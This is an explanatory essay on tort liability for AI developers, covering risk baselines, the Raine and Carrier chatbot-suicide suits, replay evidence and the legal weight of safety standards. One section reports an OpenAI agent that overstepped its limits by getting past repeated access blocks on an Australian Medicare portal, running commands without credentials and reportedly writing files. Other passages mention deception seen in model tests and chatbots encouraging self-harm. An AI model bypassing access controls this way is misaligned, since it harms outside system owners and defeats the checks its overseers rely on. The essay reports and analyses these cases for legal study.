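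The idea works because one operating system drives every car in the fleet, so the fleet's record is good evidence about each car. Human drivers provide a baseline, and crashes are easy to count. American drivers have roughly two police-reported crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, 3 million miles without a crash would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a fleet's crash rate was at most one per million miles, about half the American drivers' rate.

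Deaths are much harder to test for. American roads see about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a manufacturer would need about 500 million miles without a death to show that its self-driving cars were twice as safe. Kalra told Congress in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017) that there was no proven way to establish these vehicles' safety before widespread use, and no agreed standard for how safe they should be. Axios' *How safe is safe enough?* (2025) reported that companies were still setting that standard themselves because there were no federal rules.

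Even the human baseline is disputed. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out that it is unfair to compare a new robotaxi, driving slowly in good weather, with a human average that includes drunk drivers and twenty-year-old cars. Koopman and Widen argue that being safer than human drivers on average is not enough, and that a self-driving car must also not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive in a way that would be negligent in a human.

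Geistfeld's standard also differs from the risk-utility test because it compares the car with human drivers rather than with a safer version of the same car. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers might still lack a cheap fix that would halve its crashes again. The duty to send out updates addresses this gap only for dangers that someone has noticed.

### What a chatbot could be compared with

As with the self-driving fleet, the same version of a general-purpose model serves many users. But there is no obvious equivalent of the human driver to compare it with. Without ChatGPT, one user might have asked a doctor, another might have searched the web, and a third might have talked to nobody.

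Developers use baselines for particular dangers. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compares the help a model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021. Meta's test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Unlike OpenAI's fixed baseline, Meta's could move, because once a competitor's model offers the same dangerous help, a new model arguably no longer enables anything unique. The total risk could therefore rise without any company crossing its own threshold.

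Harm from a chatbot is also harder to count than harm from a crash, which leaves a wreck and usually a police report or an insurance claim. A suicide after months of conversation may have several causes, and the family may never see the messages. Nobody can count the people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide, either. Even perfect figures could be misleading, because a chatbot that halved the suicide rate among its users would meet Geistfeld's standard even if it encouraged some of them to die and a cheap safeguard would have prevented that encouragement.

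The proposal could work for narrower uses. A regulator could have experts grade answers about drug doses from a chatbot and from pharmacists, and require the chatbot to make half as many dangerous errors as the pharmacists. That test would not measure the dangers of companionship or hacking, so a general-purpose model would need a separate standard for each serious danger.

### The Medicare portal and harm to outsiders

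Users at least get something in return for the risk, but third parties may not. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public healthcare costs entered parts of an Australian Medicare statistics portal that the government says were not public. The AI Incident Database's *government of australia* page reports that the agent got past repeated access blocks. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, that the model had made the server run instructions without an account or password. OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity. It emailed the agency on 10 September, 84 days after the breach.

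The direct damage seems to have been small. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that the agent reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that neither side had found evidence of access to patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had also written files to an internal server. OpenAI did not confirm this in its published account, and investigators were still examining it in late September.

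Services Australia had not asked for the research and had no chance to refuse the risk. Under American law, a product claim would probably fail if OpenAI was using the agent only internally, for training or testing. A negligence claim could fail too if the only loss was financial, such as the cost of an investigation.

A marginal cost-benefit analysis should count every breach that an unconfined agent might commit, and the next server might hold patients' records. On that basis, some form of confinement looks worthwhile. A developer might argue that the analysis excuses it here, since confining an agent to approved websites makes it less useful and this breach did little harm, but that calculation is too narrow because it leaves out the other possible breaches.

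A simpler approach would be a fixed rule that no agent may bypass an access control without the owner's permission. The law already treats human burglars roughly this way. A man who breaks into an office can't defend himself by arguing that the files were worth more to him than the lock was to its owner. For intrusions like this one, the fixed rule seems better than a risk-utility calculation, because the developer would do the calculation without the server owner's involvement.

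Other safety rules already give outsiders extra protection. The British ceiling is ten times stricter for the public than for workers, who are paid and trained to deal with the danger. Without such a rule, companies tend to favour their customers. Ramakrishnan notes that carmakers often put passengers' safety well ahead of pedestrians'.

### Unknown probabilities and losses too large to pay

Nobody has statistics on how often AI catastrophes happen, so any probability in the Hand formula would be a guess, though a rough guess can still be useful. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets choosing among three safety regimes for a model that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The table adds expected losses to this example, calculated by multiplying the probability of the catastrophe by its cost to society or to the developer. It assumes that the developer is liable for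 any catastrophe but cannot lose more than its $5 billion.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss to society | Expected loss to developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

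The comprehensive regime costs $150 million more than the advanced one. It is worth having if it lowers the chance of a $200 billion loss by more than about 1 in 1,300. A regulator therefore needs to know only whether the reduction is probably larger than that, not the exact risk. If experts cannot agree even on this, the outcome depends on whether the developer has to prove that its model is safe enough or the regulator has to prove that it isn't, and the Hand formula doesn't determine who should bear that burden.

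A more serious problem is that the best regime for society is the most expensive one for the developer. As the last column of the table shows, the comprehensive regime costs the developer $205 million in total, compared with $75 million for the advanced regime and $60 million for the basic one. The developer has little reason to pay for further safety because bankruptcy limits what it can lose.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives such a developer better incentives than strict liability, because a careful developer may escape liability. His figures only partly support this. If a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer would spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is better than $60 million for the basic regime. But the Hand formula calls for the comprehensive regime, and a purely self-interested developer would not spend $200 million to avoid expected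 damages of at most $100 million, though it might do so to protect its reputation.

Compulsory insurance would make more money available for damages, but insurers' funds are limited too. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped liability for American nuclear accidents at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the damage an accident could cause, so nuclear regulators also control how operators build and run their plants. For AI catastrophes on this scale, a limit on residual risk would likewise have to apply before release, since no later award of damages could enforce it.

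### Benefits to others, and hindsight

Strict limits can also prevent a great deal of good. A developer that had to pay for every overdose, for example, might make its chatbot refuse all questions about safe drug doses. Weil proposes subsidising the kinds of AI development that benefit other people. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the decision about drug doses, because the developer would collect the money and still save on damages by refusing. Only a subsidy for those particular answers would help, and he doubts that any legislature could design one for every useful capability.

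This objection is strongest against a fixed ceiling, which applies regardless of benefits. It is a good reason to reserve ceilings for a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons or with breaking into other people's systems, and to use cost-benefit reasoning or ALARP for ordinary advice.

Hindsight creates the opposite worry for developers. People who know an accident happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was, and every juror knows about the injury. A developer can get some protection by recording its estimates and acceptance criteria before release, as ISO 14971 requires of medical device makers, but claimants could use the same record against it. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would risk punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant, if it defended a release by saying it could not reduce the danger any further. He found no case in which an AI developer had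 tried this defense. Developers all say instead that they took reasonable precautions.

An official limit would give developers a more comfortable answer, because someone else would have decided that the remaining risk was tolerable.

### What needs a political decision

Before release, risk-utility reasoning can help specify which safeguards a developer should compare and what it should measure about each. It can also identify precautions that cost so little, compared with the harm they might prevent, that leaving them out would be unjustified on any plausible estimate of the probability of that harm. A regulator could require those precautions without deciding how much overall risk is acceptable.

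The overall limit depends on questions that calculation can't answer, such as how much a life is worth compared with millions of useful answers, and whether outsiders deserve more protection than users. Britain published its figures after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The inquiry's inspector had recommended that the government's safety experts set out tolerable levels of risk for public discussion. Those experts could describe a reactor's risks, but they had no special authority to decide how many deaths the public should accept in return for electricity.

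California's SB 53 defines how much harm from AI counts as catastrophic, but it sets no maximum probability for a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check that developers are investigating and reducing their risks properly. Such a body could find that a developer's risk estimate of 1 in 1,000 was too optimistic, but it could not decide whether that risk was too high unless a legislature had first set a limit or authorized the body to set one.

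## How an injured person could prove a defect the evaluations missed

The frontier AI laws now in force set no maximum risk, so someone a model has already hurt must usually show that it was too dangerous. To win a product claim, that person must prove that the model was defective, that they suffered damage the law compensates, and that the defect helped to cause it. Death and bodily injury clearly count as damage. Defect and causation are harder to prove because the developer holds most of the records. In papers now before the San Francisco County Superior Court, which has coordinated the ChatGPT cases, the families' lawyers predicted they would have to review terabytes of data and question numerous expert witnesses.

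### The dispute over testing in *Raine*

Adam Raine's parents filed their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), in August 2025. They amended it in October but still claim defective design and failure to warn, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Altman face amended California complaint over suicide* (2025). They allege that testing was rushed and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled safety staff who wanted more time to look for ways the model could cause harm before its launch on 13 May 2024.

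The parents also use OpenAI's own scores. GPT-4o got a perfect score when requests for self-harm instructions were tested as single questions, but only 73.5 per cent in conversations of several turns. Both figures come from the GPT-5 system card, which OpenAI published in August 2025.

This gap is probably the family's best evidence about the testing. It doesn't mean that GPT-4o failed in a quarter of real conversations, since test conversations are rarely typical. OpenAI could also object that it published the lower score 15 months after the launch. The parents would have to show that a careful company would have run such a test in May 2024. That should not be very hard, because ChatGPT had been out for 18 months by then and people were already having long conversations with it.

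Other evidence of a defect doesn't depend on scores. The *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.* complaint alleges that OpenAI's Model Spec, the rulebook for how its models should behave, required GPT-4o to refuse requests about self-harm but also to "assume best intentions" and not ask users what they meant. It adds that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text, so OpenAI could have made it end conversations about suicide in the same way. This shows that the safeguard was technically feasible, but it is weaker evidence that the safeguard was wise, because a user who can't get song lyrics loses little, while ending a conversation with someone in distress could do harm.

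OpenAI answered in November 2025. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that the company cited its testing and attributed the death at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It also blamed his failure to heed warnings and other people's failure to respond to his distress. Its terms of use forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm, and Euronews (2025) reports that the company also said a teenager needed a parent's consent to use it. OpenAI also invoked Section 230, a federal statute that largely shields online platforms from liability for what other people post. Whether the statute covers text generated by a company's own model is unsettled.

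The misuse defence is weak because a company that bans a use in its terms has foreseen it, and in California a foreseeable misuse usually reduces the damages without defeating the claim. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times supports both sides, because it shows that a safeguard was working but also that the system repeatedly detected danger and the conversations continued.

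### Causes outside the product

OpenAI argues more broadly that ChatGPT did not cause the death. In its filing, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says Adam told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

This does not defeat the claim by itself. California requires the defect to be a substantial factor in the harm, not the sole cause, and a defendant generally cannot escape liability because the person it injured was already vulnerable. However, American courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold a careless defendant liable for a suicide, often treating the person's own decision as a break in the chain of causation. The parents will therefore need to persuade jurors that the model's replies changed what Adam did.

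The main evidence is the chat history, and the two sides disagree about what it shows as a whole. OpenAI complains in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the parents quoted selected passages, and says it gave the court the transcripts under seal. In a December update, it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

The parties will probably also dispute how much jurors can hear about the rest of a teenager's life. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports such a dispute in the social media litigation, where the two sides argued in a California court over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the claimants' homes.

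Causation may be easier to prove where the model gave practical instructions. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit that the parents of a woman with epilepsy filed against OpenAI in October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. They would have to show that she followed the schedule and that the lower dose led to her death, and doctors can give evidence on both. Doctors cannot say with similar confidence what a 16-year-old would have done if a chatbot had answered him differently.

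### Replaying the conversation

A chat log proves what the model wrote, but not whether the reply was a fluke or something the model tended to do, or whether a safer version would have answered better. To find out, an expert can give the model the original conversation up to a chosen message and have it write the next reply many times.

An expert may need to replay a message many times to reproduce a harmful reply. Suppose the model gives that reply once in 50 attempts on average. An expert who replays the message ten times has an 82 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰) of seeing no harmful reply, so ten clean replays are weak evidence in the developer's defence. The expert would need 149 replays to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the harmful reply at least once.

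The expert also needs the exact model version, the system prompt, the filters and any memories the product had stored about the user. Only the developer is likely to have all of these. Even if the developer keeps the weights of a retired version, outsiders who used that version only through an app cannot run it without the developer's help. A claimant's lawyers would be wise to demand early that the developer preserve all of this material.

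*Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, a June 2026 complaint, shows why the version matters. Kristie Carrier's daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide in July 2025. Carrier alleges that ChatGPT responded appropriately when Alice mentioned suicide in March 2024, but that later updates made it more emotionally engaging and less safe. The complaint lists updates in November 2024, January 2025 and April 2025, and says that more followed until July. OpenAI soon withdrew the April update.

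Alice's own messages also became darker over those months, and the complaint describes one of the model's replies in January 2025 as encouraging her to seek human contact. It is impossible to tell from the logs alone how much the updates changed the model's replies and how much her messages did. Replaying her June 2025 messages on the March 2024 version could show this. If the old version regularly gave safer answers, it would also be a reasonable alternative design that OpenAI had once sold.

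A replay of the conversation is evidence about the model's design. Even a perfect one cannot show how the user would have reacted to a safer answer or what they would have written next, so jurors have to judge that themselves.

Records made at the time may be more persuasive than a later reconstruction. The *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.* complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. It also alleges that the software gave Adam's last photograph, which showed his preparations for suicide, a self-harm score of 0 per cent, although OpenAI's documents put its accuracy at up to 99.8 per cent. If these allegations are correct, the flags support the claim that OpenAI could have intervened, and the photograph's score is an example of a safeguard that did very well in tests but failed when it was most needed.

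Statements by staff can also help. The Decoder quotes an OpenAI developer who described GPT-4o as "insufficiently aligned". But claimants need experts to explain this material to a jury, and Ramakrishnan warns that such experts may be hard to find. Many independent evaluators used to work for the leading developers, some probably still own shares in them, and their organisations depend on those developers for access to models.

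### Inferring a defect from the accident

Sometimes a claimant can reach a jury without identifying what was wrong with the product. If the driver's seat of a new car collapses while the car is stopped at a red light, people can suspect a defect without an engineer's help. Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) lets jurors infer a defect when the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from one and was not solely the result of something else. Lawyers call this the malfunction doctrine, and many states accept it.

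The doctrine works best where a product plainly fails to do what its maker intended, so it fits the chatbot suits awkwardly. Adam Raine's parents insist that his death "was not a glitch or unforeseen edge case". They could still argue malfunction as an alternative, using OpenAI's rulebook to show what the company intended. A model has malfunctioned, in the ordinary sense of the word, if it helps a teenager plan his suicide after its maker has told it to refuse.

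Ramakrishnan wants courts to adopt a similar rule in negligence, so that it would also cover models that are not products or that nobody sold. Negligence already has a doctrine of this kind, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In its modern form, jurors may infer carelessness from an accident that ordinarily happens because someone in the defendant's position was careless. He proposes two ways of deciding when a model's behaviour should count:

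- The model acts much as a human agent might, and the act would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a human had done it.
- The model violates a clear safety expectation held by its users or by other people.

Either version would cover a chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself or confirms his delusion that relatives are plotting to murder him. The claimant could then take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness, and the jury could find for either side. Ramakrishnan also mentions a stronger form, in which the developer would lose unless it proved that it had probably not been negligent.

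The justification is that such behaviour strongly suggests the developer either omitted a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk, or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. A developer whose model passed its evaluations will reply that it tested carefully and the failure was too rare to find.

That explanation is sometimes plausible. Suppose a careful developer has reduced flagrant failures to one in 10 million conversations, and its model handles a billion conversations a month. It will still produce 100 such failures a month, and by the rule of three the developer would have needed about 30 million clean trials to rule out a higher rate. A single terrible reply could therefore come from a careful developer or a careless one. This matters less under section 3, where jurors infer a defect in the product, than in a negligence claim, where care defeats the claim. Under section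 3, the car maker with the collapsing seat cannot defend itself by showing that it inspected its seats carefully.

Bad luck is a poor explanation when a model gives the same person dangerous answers in dozens of conversations over months, on a subject the developer knew was hazardous. A perfect score on single questions does little to support that explanation. Even the stronger form of Ramakrishnan's rule seems fair in these cases, since the developer has the test records and can show what it tried. If a thoroughly tested model gives one bizarre reply, only the weaker form seems justified, and jurors should be free to accept the test record as an answer.

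One objection is that claimants who no longer need to prove carelessness will stop looking for evidence of it, so the public will learn less about how companies behave. Ramakrishnan replies that it would be wrong to burden people who have good claims in order to inform the public. He adds that the prospect of punitive damages still gives claimants a reason to investigate, and the Raine parents' allegations that the launch was rushed support this point.

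### Risks that no test could have found

Whether a developer is liable for a danger that nobody could have discovered depends on the claim. A developer is not liable in negligence, because reasonable care extends only to foreseeable risks. Section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) has the same limit. For warnings, California's Supreme Court held in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991) that a maker must warn only of risks that were known, or knowable from the best scientific knowledge of the time. The main exception is the consumer expectations test, which Ramakrishnan calls arguably the only truly strict form of liability for design. Under that test, a product can be defective because it is less safe than its users reasonably expected, even if its maker could not have known of the danger.

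A harm can also be foreseeable even if nobody tested for it. Courts generally expect a defendant to foresee the type of harm, not the exact sequence of events, and a company is responsible for what reasonable testing would have revealed. OpenAI could hardly call a user's suicide unforeseeable when it tested for self-harm and banned it in its terms. It would have a better argument if a model developed a tendency that no researcher had described.

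A defect is harder to prove when a third party does the harm. A woman has sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has asked the court to dismiss the case, saying it could not have known what the shooter planned. Any developer can foresee that a few of its many users will plan violence, but the dispute is over whether OpenAI should have recognised that this user was doing so. A general safety score has little bearing on that question.

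Test results can make a risk foreseeable. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The court stressed that the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that fraud was a particular risk. Ramakrishnan argues by analogy that developers have seen models deceive people in tests and should therefore take care not to release one that commits fraud. On this reasoning, a developer that observed deception in one evaluation could not argue that a later fraud was unforeseeable just because the model had passed all the others.

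### Why developers may prefer not to look

This adds to developers' reasons not to investigate. Strict liability would not remove those reasons. The claimant would no longer have to prove what the developer knew, but a report that a model encourages delusions may still help prove that the model caused the injury. Running no tests would also be risky, because jurors could find that careless. A company that cares only about lawsuits may be safest running many tests that its model is likely to pass and few that might reveal something new.

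All makers of dangerous products face this temptation. Ramakrishnan thinks it is worse in AI because so much of the expertise is inside the companies, and the public relies on them to discover what their models can do. He suggests several changes that legislatures could consider:

- A developer that is liable for an injury would pay extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the incident, or had not made reasonable efforts to do so.
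- It would also pay extra if it had not hired competent, independent outsiders to look for risks of that kind.
- After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable for failing to hire such outsiders.
- Similar penalties could apply if the developer had omitted a precaution that a comparable company used and that might have prevented the catastrophe.

These would make ignorance more expensive for developers, but only if someone sued and won. Ramakrishnan doubts that they would be enough without a legal duty to investigate before anyone is hurt, backed by independent checks. European law addresses the imbalance of information differently, with rules that can require a defendant to disclose evidence.

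In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues against new legislation of this sort. He believes that general legal principles, which judges develop case by case, can deal with AI as they dealt with earlier inventions. He also thinks that legislators know too little about where a technology is going, and that the largest companies tend to shape the rules meant to restrain them. His warning about corporate influence is a good reason to keep an inspector independent of the industry. But judges can develop the law sensibly only if the facts come out in court, and a developer that never ran the test that would have revealed a defect has no result to disclose.

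## What compliance with safety standards does to a claim in US law

In most American courts, proof that a developer ran every legally required evaluation would help its defence but would not by itself defeat a claim that the product was defective. Section 4 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability gives the usual rule. A product that violates a safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risk that the statute or regulation was meant to reduce. If the product complies, jurors may count that in its favour, but they may still find it defective.

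Negligence law has much the same rule. Under section 288C of the Restatement (Second), obeying a statute or regulation does not prevent a finding of negligence "where a reasonable man would take additional precautions". Breaking one is often negligence per se, meaning the violation itself proves carelessness and the claimant only has to show that it caused the injury. According to *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*, a law review article, critics of tort law urged courts and legislatures to give compliance more weight, but the drafters of the Restatement (Third) declined. The default rule is settled in most states, although several legislatures have changed it.

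### Why a legal standard is a floor

The best-known case on the subject concerns industry custom rather than law. In 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, lost their barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. The crews would have taken shelter if they had heard the radio forecasts, but neither tug had a working receiver. The owners replied that most tugs had none. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. Kierans and colleagues note that a radio cost little compared with the cargo a storm could destroy.

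Regulators can also lag, and they write one rule in advance for every company, while jurors look at a single injury and can ask what this company knew. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, argue that this matters especially for AI, where the technology changes quickly and companies know far more than their regulators. They also think it is harder for an industry to influence many courts than one agency. Congress has sometimes provided by statute that compliance does not rule out liability. Federal car safety law, for example, describes its standards as minimum standards, and a carmaker that meets them is not exempt from liability at common law.

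The argument is weaker when a regulator has studied the exact danger at issue. Under the commentary to section 4, a court may occasionally treat compliance as conclusive if the standard is recent, addresses the very issue in the case and came from a thorough, expert process. California's SB 53 is recent, but it concerns catastrophes, so it would not meet the second condition in a chatbot suicide case.

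### The Ford Pinto

The Ford Pinto is the usual example of a dangerous car that met the federal standard in force, but that standard did not cover the danger, which was fuel leaks in rear-end crashes. When Ford built the 1972 model, the federal rule on fuel leaks required only a head-on crash test into a barrier at 30 miles per hour. A rear-end test did not apply until the 1977 models.

In May 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind at between 28 and 37 miles per hour. The Pinto burst into flames, killing the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeal court described Ford's own crash tests, in which prototypes leaked fuel after a rear impact at 21 miles per hour. It also described changes, costing $15.30 a car, that would have kept the tank safe at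 34 to 38 miles per hour. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld the result.

A family suing over a chatbot could make the same argument about SB 53, which does not require tests of how a model treats suicidal users. Ford's own tests had also revealed the danger, which made its position worse. GPT-4o's lower score in longer conversations might hurt OpenAI in a similar way, although OpenAI published that score after the launch, while Ford had its results before it sold the car.

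### How courts use standards in practice

Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, examined how these rules work in reported cases. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability", read the results and kept 107 cases with relevant discussion of standards. They say the sample is not comprehensive and too small for econometric analysis. They sorted the cases partly by what a party was trying to prove with a standard. The table gives one of their cases for each purpose, with a possible AI equivalent added.

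| Purpose | Example from the survey | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Breaking a federal permit condition supported negligence per se, while private standards were only evidence (*Saunders*) | A developer breaks a testing duty set by statute |
| Carelessness or defect | International machine standards were one factor for jurors to weigh (*Bhoodai*) | A model passes or fails a recognised self-harm test |
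| Feasibility | A later stability standard helped show that a safer design had been possible (*Sappington*) | A later standard requires a crisis protocol |
| Knowledge | A 1975 standard could not alone prove what the industry knew in 1974 (*Fillingane*) | A benchmark comes out after the injury |
| User's fault | The judge excluded a hammer standard that jurors might have thought was binding on the user (*Whyte*) | A developer cites guidance on safe chatbot use |
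| Misleading claims | An expert could testify that a company advertised compliance without testing for it (*Herrera*) | A developer advertises a standard it never tested against |
| Punitive damages | A forklift's compliance defeated the claim for them (*Hernandez*) | A developer cites its passed evaluations |

Their central finding is that compliance is almost never conclusive and noncompliance is rarely sufficient by itself. The second half may seem to conflict with section 4, under which breaking a safety regulation makes a product defective. This is probably because many of the standards in the sample are private, and a company that ignores a private standard has not broken the law.

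Hurwitz and Lu do not count how many of the 107 cases went each way, so "almost never" is their judgement rather than a measurement. They also disclose that they gave ChatGPT 5.2 Pro their case summaries and outlines, asked it to look for further patterns, had it draft the survey and the discussion of AI, and then revised the text. They prompted it to look for false citations, but at least one error remains, in a footnote that merges a Pennsylvania case and a New York case into a single Michigan case. It is safer to look up any case from the article before relying on it. The central finding is more reliable because it agrees with both Restatements.

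Many disputes in the survey were about whether jurors should hear about a standard at all. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023) that a maker facing a strict liability claim over a product's design cannot use compliance with government or industry standards to show that the product was safe. The court thought such evidence would shift attention from the product to the maker's conduct. A developer facing such a claim in Pennsylvania might be unable to tell jurors that its model had passed the required evaluations. It could still argue that the underlying results are admissible because they describe how the model behaves.

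California takes a middle position. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), its Supreme Court allowed evidence of industry custom in a strict liability case only for limited purposes, such as showing whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. If a court treats ChatGPT as a product, OpenAI might therefore be able to use other developers' practices to argue that a safeguard was impractical, but not to argue that it was as careful as everyone else.

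### Character.AI and Tesla

Hurwitz and Lu read *Garcia*, the suit over the Character.AI app, as a sign that courts may apply ordinary negligence and product law to chatbots before formal AI safety standards mature. They wonder what "industry practice" means when a handful of companies set it. They also note that a claimant would offer safeguards added after a lawsuit as proof that the company could have acted sooner, but the rules of evidence restrict the use of later repairs, partly so that companies are not afraid to make them. Hurwitz and Lu think early settlements like the one in *Garcia* may slow the development of the law.

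Their other example is *Benavides v. Tesla*, a suit over a fatal crash involving the company's Autopilot system. Tesla wanted to cite SAE J3016, an engineering classification of driving automation, to show that the system was only "level 2" and needed the driver's full attention. The plaintiffs objected that this would prejudice the jury, but the judge allowed it. In August 2025 the jury nevertheless ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million. SAE J3016 does not certify that systems are safe, so the verdict is weak evidence about how jurors would treat a real safety test. But it does show that a company can lose even when the judge lets jurors hear about a standard it cites.

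### Who set the test

A government body's test is likely to impress jurors most, because the body has no financial stake in the model's release. However, section 4 concerns compliance with statutes and regulations, and the federal early-access scheme for AI models is voluntary, so a good result under that scheme would be ordinary evidence with no special status.

Consensus standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members agree on a common text. In *Bhoodai*, the court trusted ISO standards partly because of how ISO develops them. In *Fayerweather v. Menard*, also in the survey, the court noted concerns about whether the committee behind a voluntary standard represented a broad enough range of interests. Claimants will probably raise the same objection to AI standards, because AI developers' employees are among the people with the most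 relevant expertise.

The main AI standards also concern how a company is run. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for managing AI risks, and a company can get a certificate for meeting them. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary guidance on similar subjects. A certificate would help show that a developer had a sensible process, which matters in a negligence claim, but it would do little to show whether a particular model was defective.

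Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary frameworks like this one already carry legal force, because American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice. Hurwitz and Lu are more cautious, pointing out that custom is persuasive when it reflects long experience, and AI standards are too new for that. The two positions are compatible. A developer would have to explain why it ignored a well-known framework, but could still be liable for omitting an obvious precaution even if it followed the framework.

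Compliance with a developer's own framework is the weakest defense, since it shows only that the company met a target it had set for itself. Violating the framework can hurt the developer more than compliance helps, because courts have accepted a company's departure from its own safety practice as evidence of negligence where the departure increased the risk. But a published promise does not automatically create a duty to the public. According to Hurwitz and Lu, courts usually require proof that someone relied on the promise or that it made the danger worse.

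SB 53 complicates this because it prohibits large developers from breaking their published frameworks. A claimant could therefore argue that a breach is negligence per se, though no court appears to have decided this. The argument would work only for some injuries, because the claimant must belong to the group the statute protects and suffer the kind of harm it addresses. Victims of a large AI-assisted cyberattack might qualify, but a family bereaved by one suicide probably would not.

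The violation must also be related to the injury. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient sued an unlicensed practitioner, and New York's highest court held that the missing licence did not by itself prove careless treatment. By the same reasoning, publishing a framework a month late would break the law but would not prove that the developer's model was dangerous.

### States that presume a compliant product safe

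Some legislatures have given compliance more weight. Under a 2003 Texas statute, a manufacturer is presumed not liable for a design that met a mandatory federal safety standard, if the standard "governed the product risk that allegedly caused harm". The claimant can rebut the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government or misrepresented it.

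The Texas Supreme Court showed in June 2024 how powerful this presumption can be. Sarah Milburn, 23, was riding in the middle of the back row of a Honda Odyssey minivan. The seat belt hung from the ceiling and had a lower anchor that owners could detach to fold the seat away. The anchor was detached, so when she buckled the belt it crossed her chest but not her lap. In a crash the strap caught her neck and left her quadriplegic. Her lawyers asked 53 people to fasten the belt with the anchor detached, and 50 did it wrong. Honda had never run such a test because, it said, the technology was not new. Jurors found the design defective and the federal standard inadequate, and the trial court ordered Honda to pay just under $26 million.

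The Supreme Court reversed the judgment. Justice Lehrmann, in *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn*, explained that the federal standard expressly allowed detachable belts in that seat and the regulator had considered the risk of misuse before allowing them. Proof that the belt was dangerous was therefore not enough to show the standard was inadequate, because otherwise the presumption would have no effect.

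Justice Devine, dissenting in *American Honda v. Milburn*, objected that the majority had left claimants only two realistic ways to rebut the presumption: showing that the regulator's reasoning was arbitrary or seriously incomplete, or that later developments had made the standard out of date. He thought this made a rebuttable presumption conclusive. Justice Blacklock, who joined the majority, agreed with the dissent that the statute lets juries, rather than agencies, decide whether a federal standard is adequate. Utah's presumption is easier to rebut. Jurors learn from it that compliance is significant, but a claimant can overcome it with the same proof needed to show that the product was unreasonably dangerous.

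Lehrmann lists ten other states with similar presumptions, including Florida, Colorado and Michigan. Michigan once went much further for medicines. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a drug, its maker was not liable for injuries the drug caused, with a few exceptions. Michigan has since repealed that rule.

An AI developer could not use the Texas presumption today, because there is no mandatory federal safety standard for AI models. Consensus standards are private, but they can gain legal force if a government agency adopts them. In a Michigan case from the survey, a federal agency's adoption of a private body's electrical standards helped the manufacturer claim that state's presumption.

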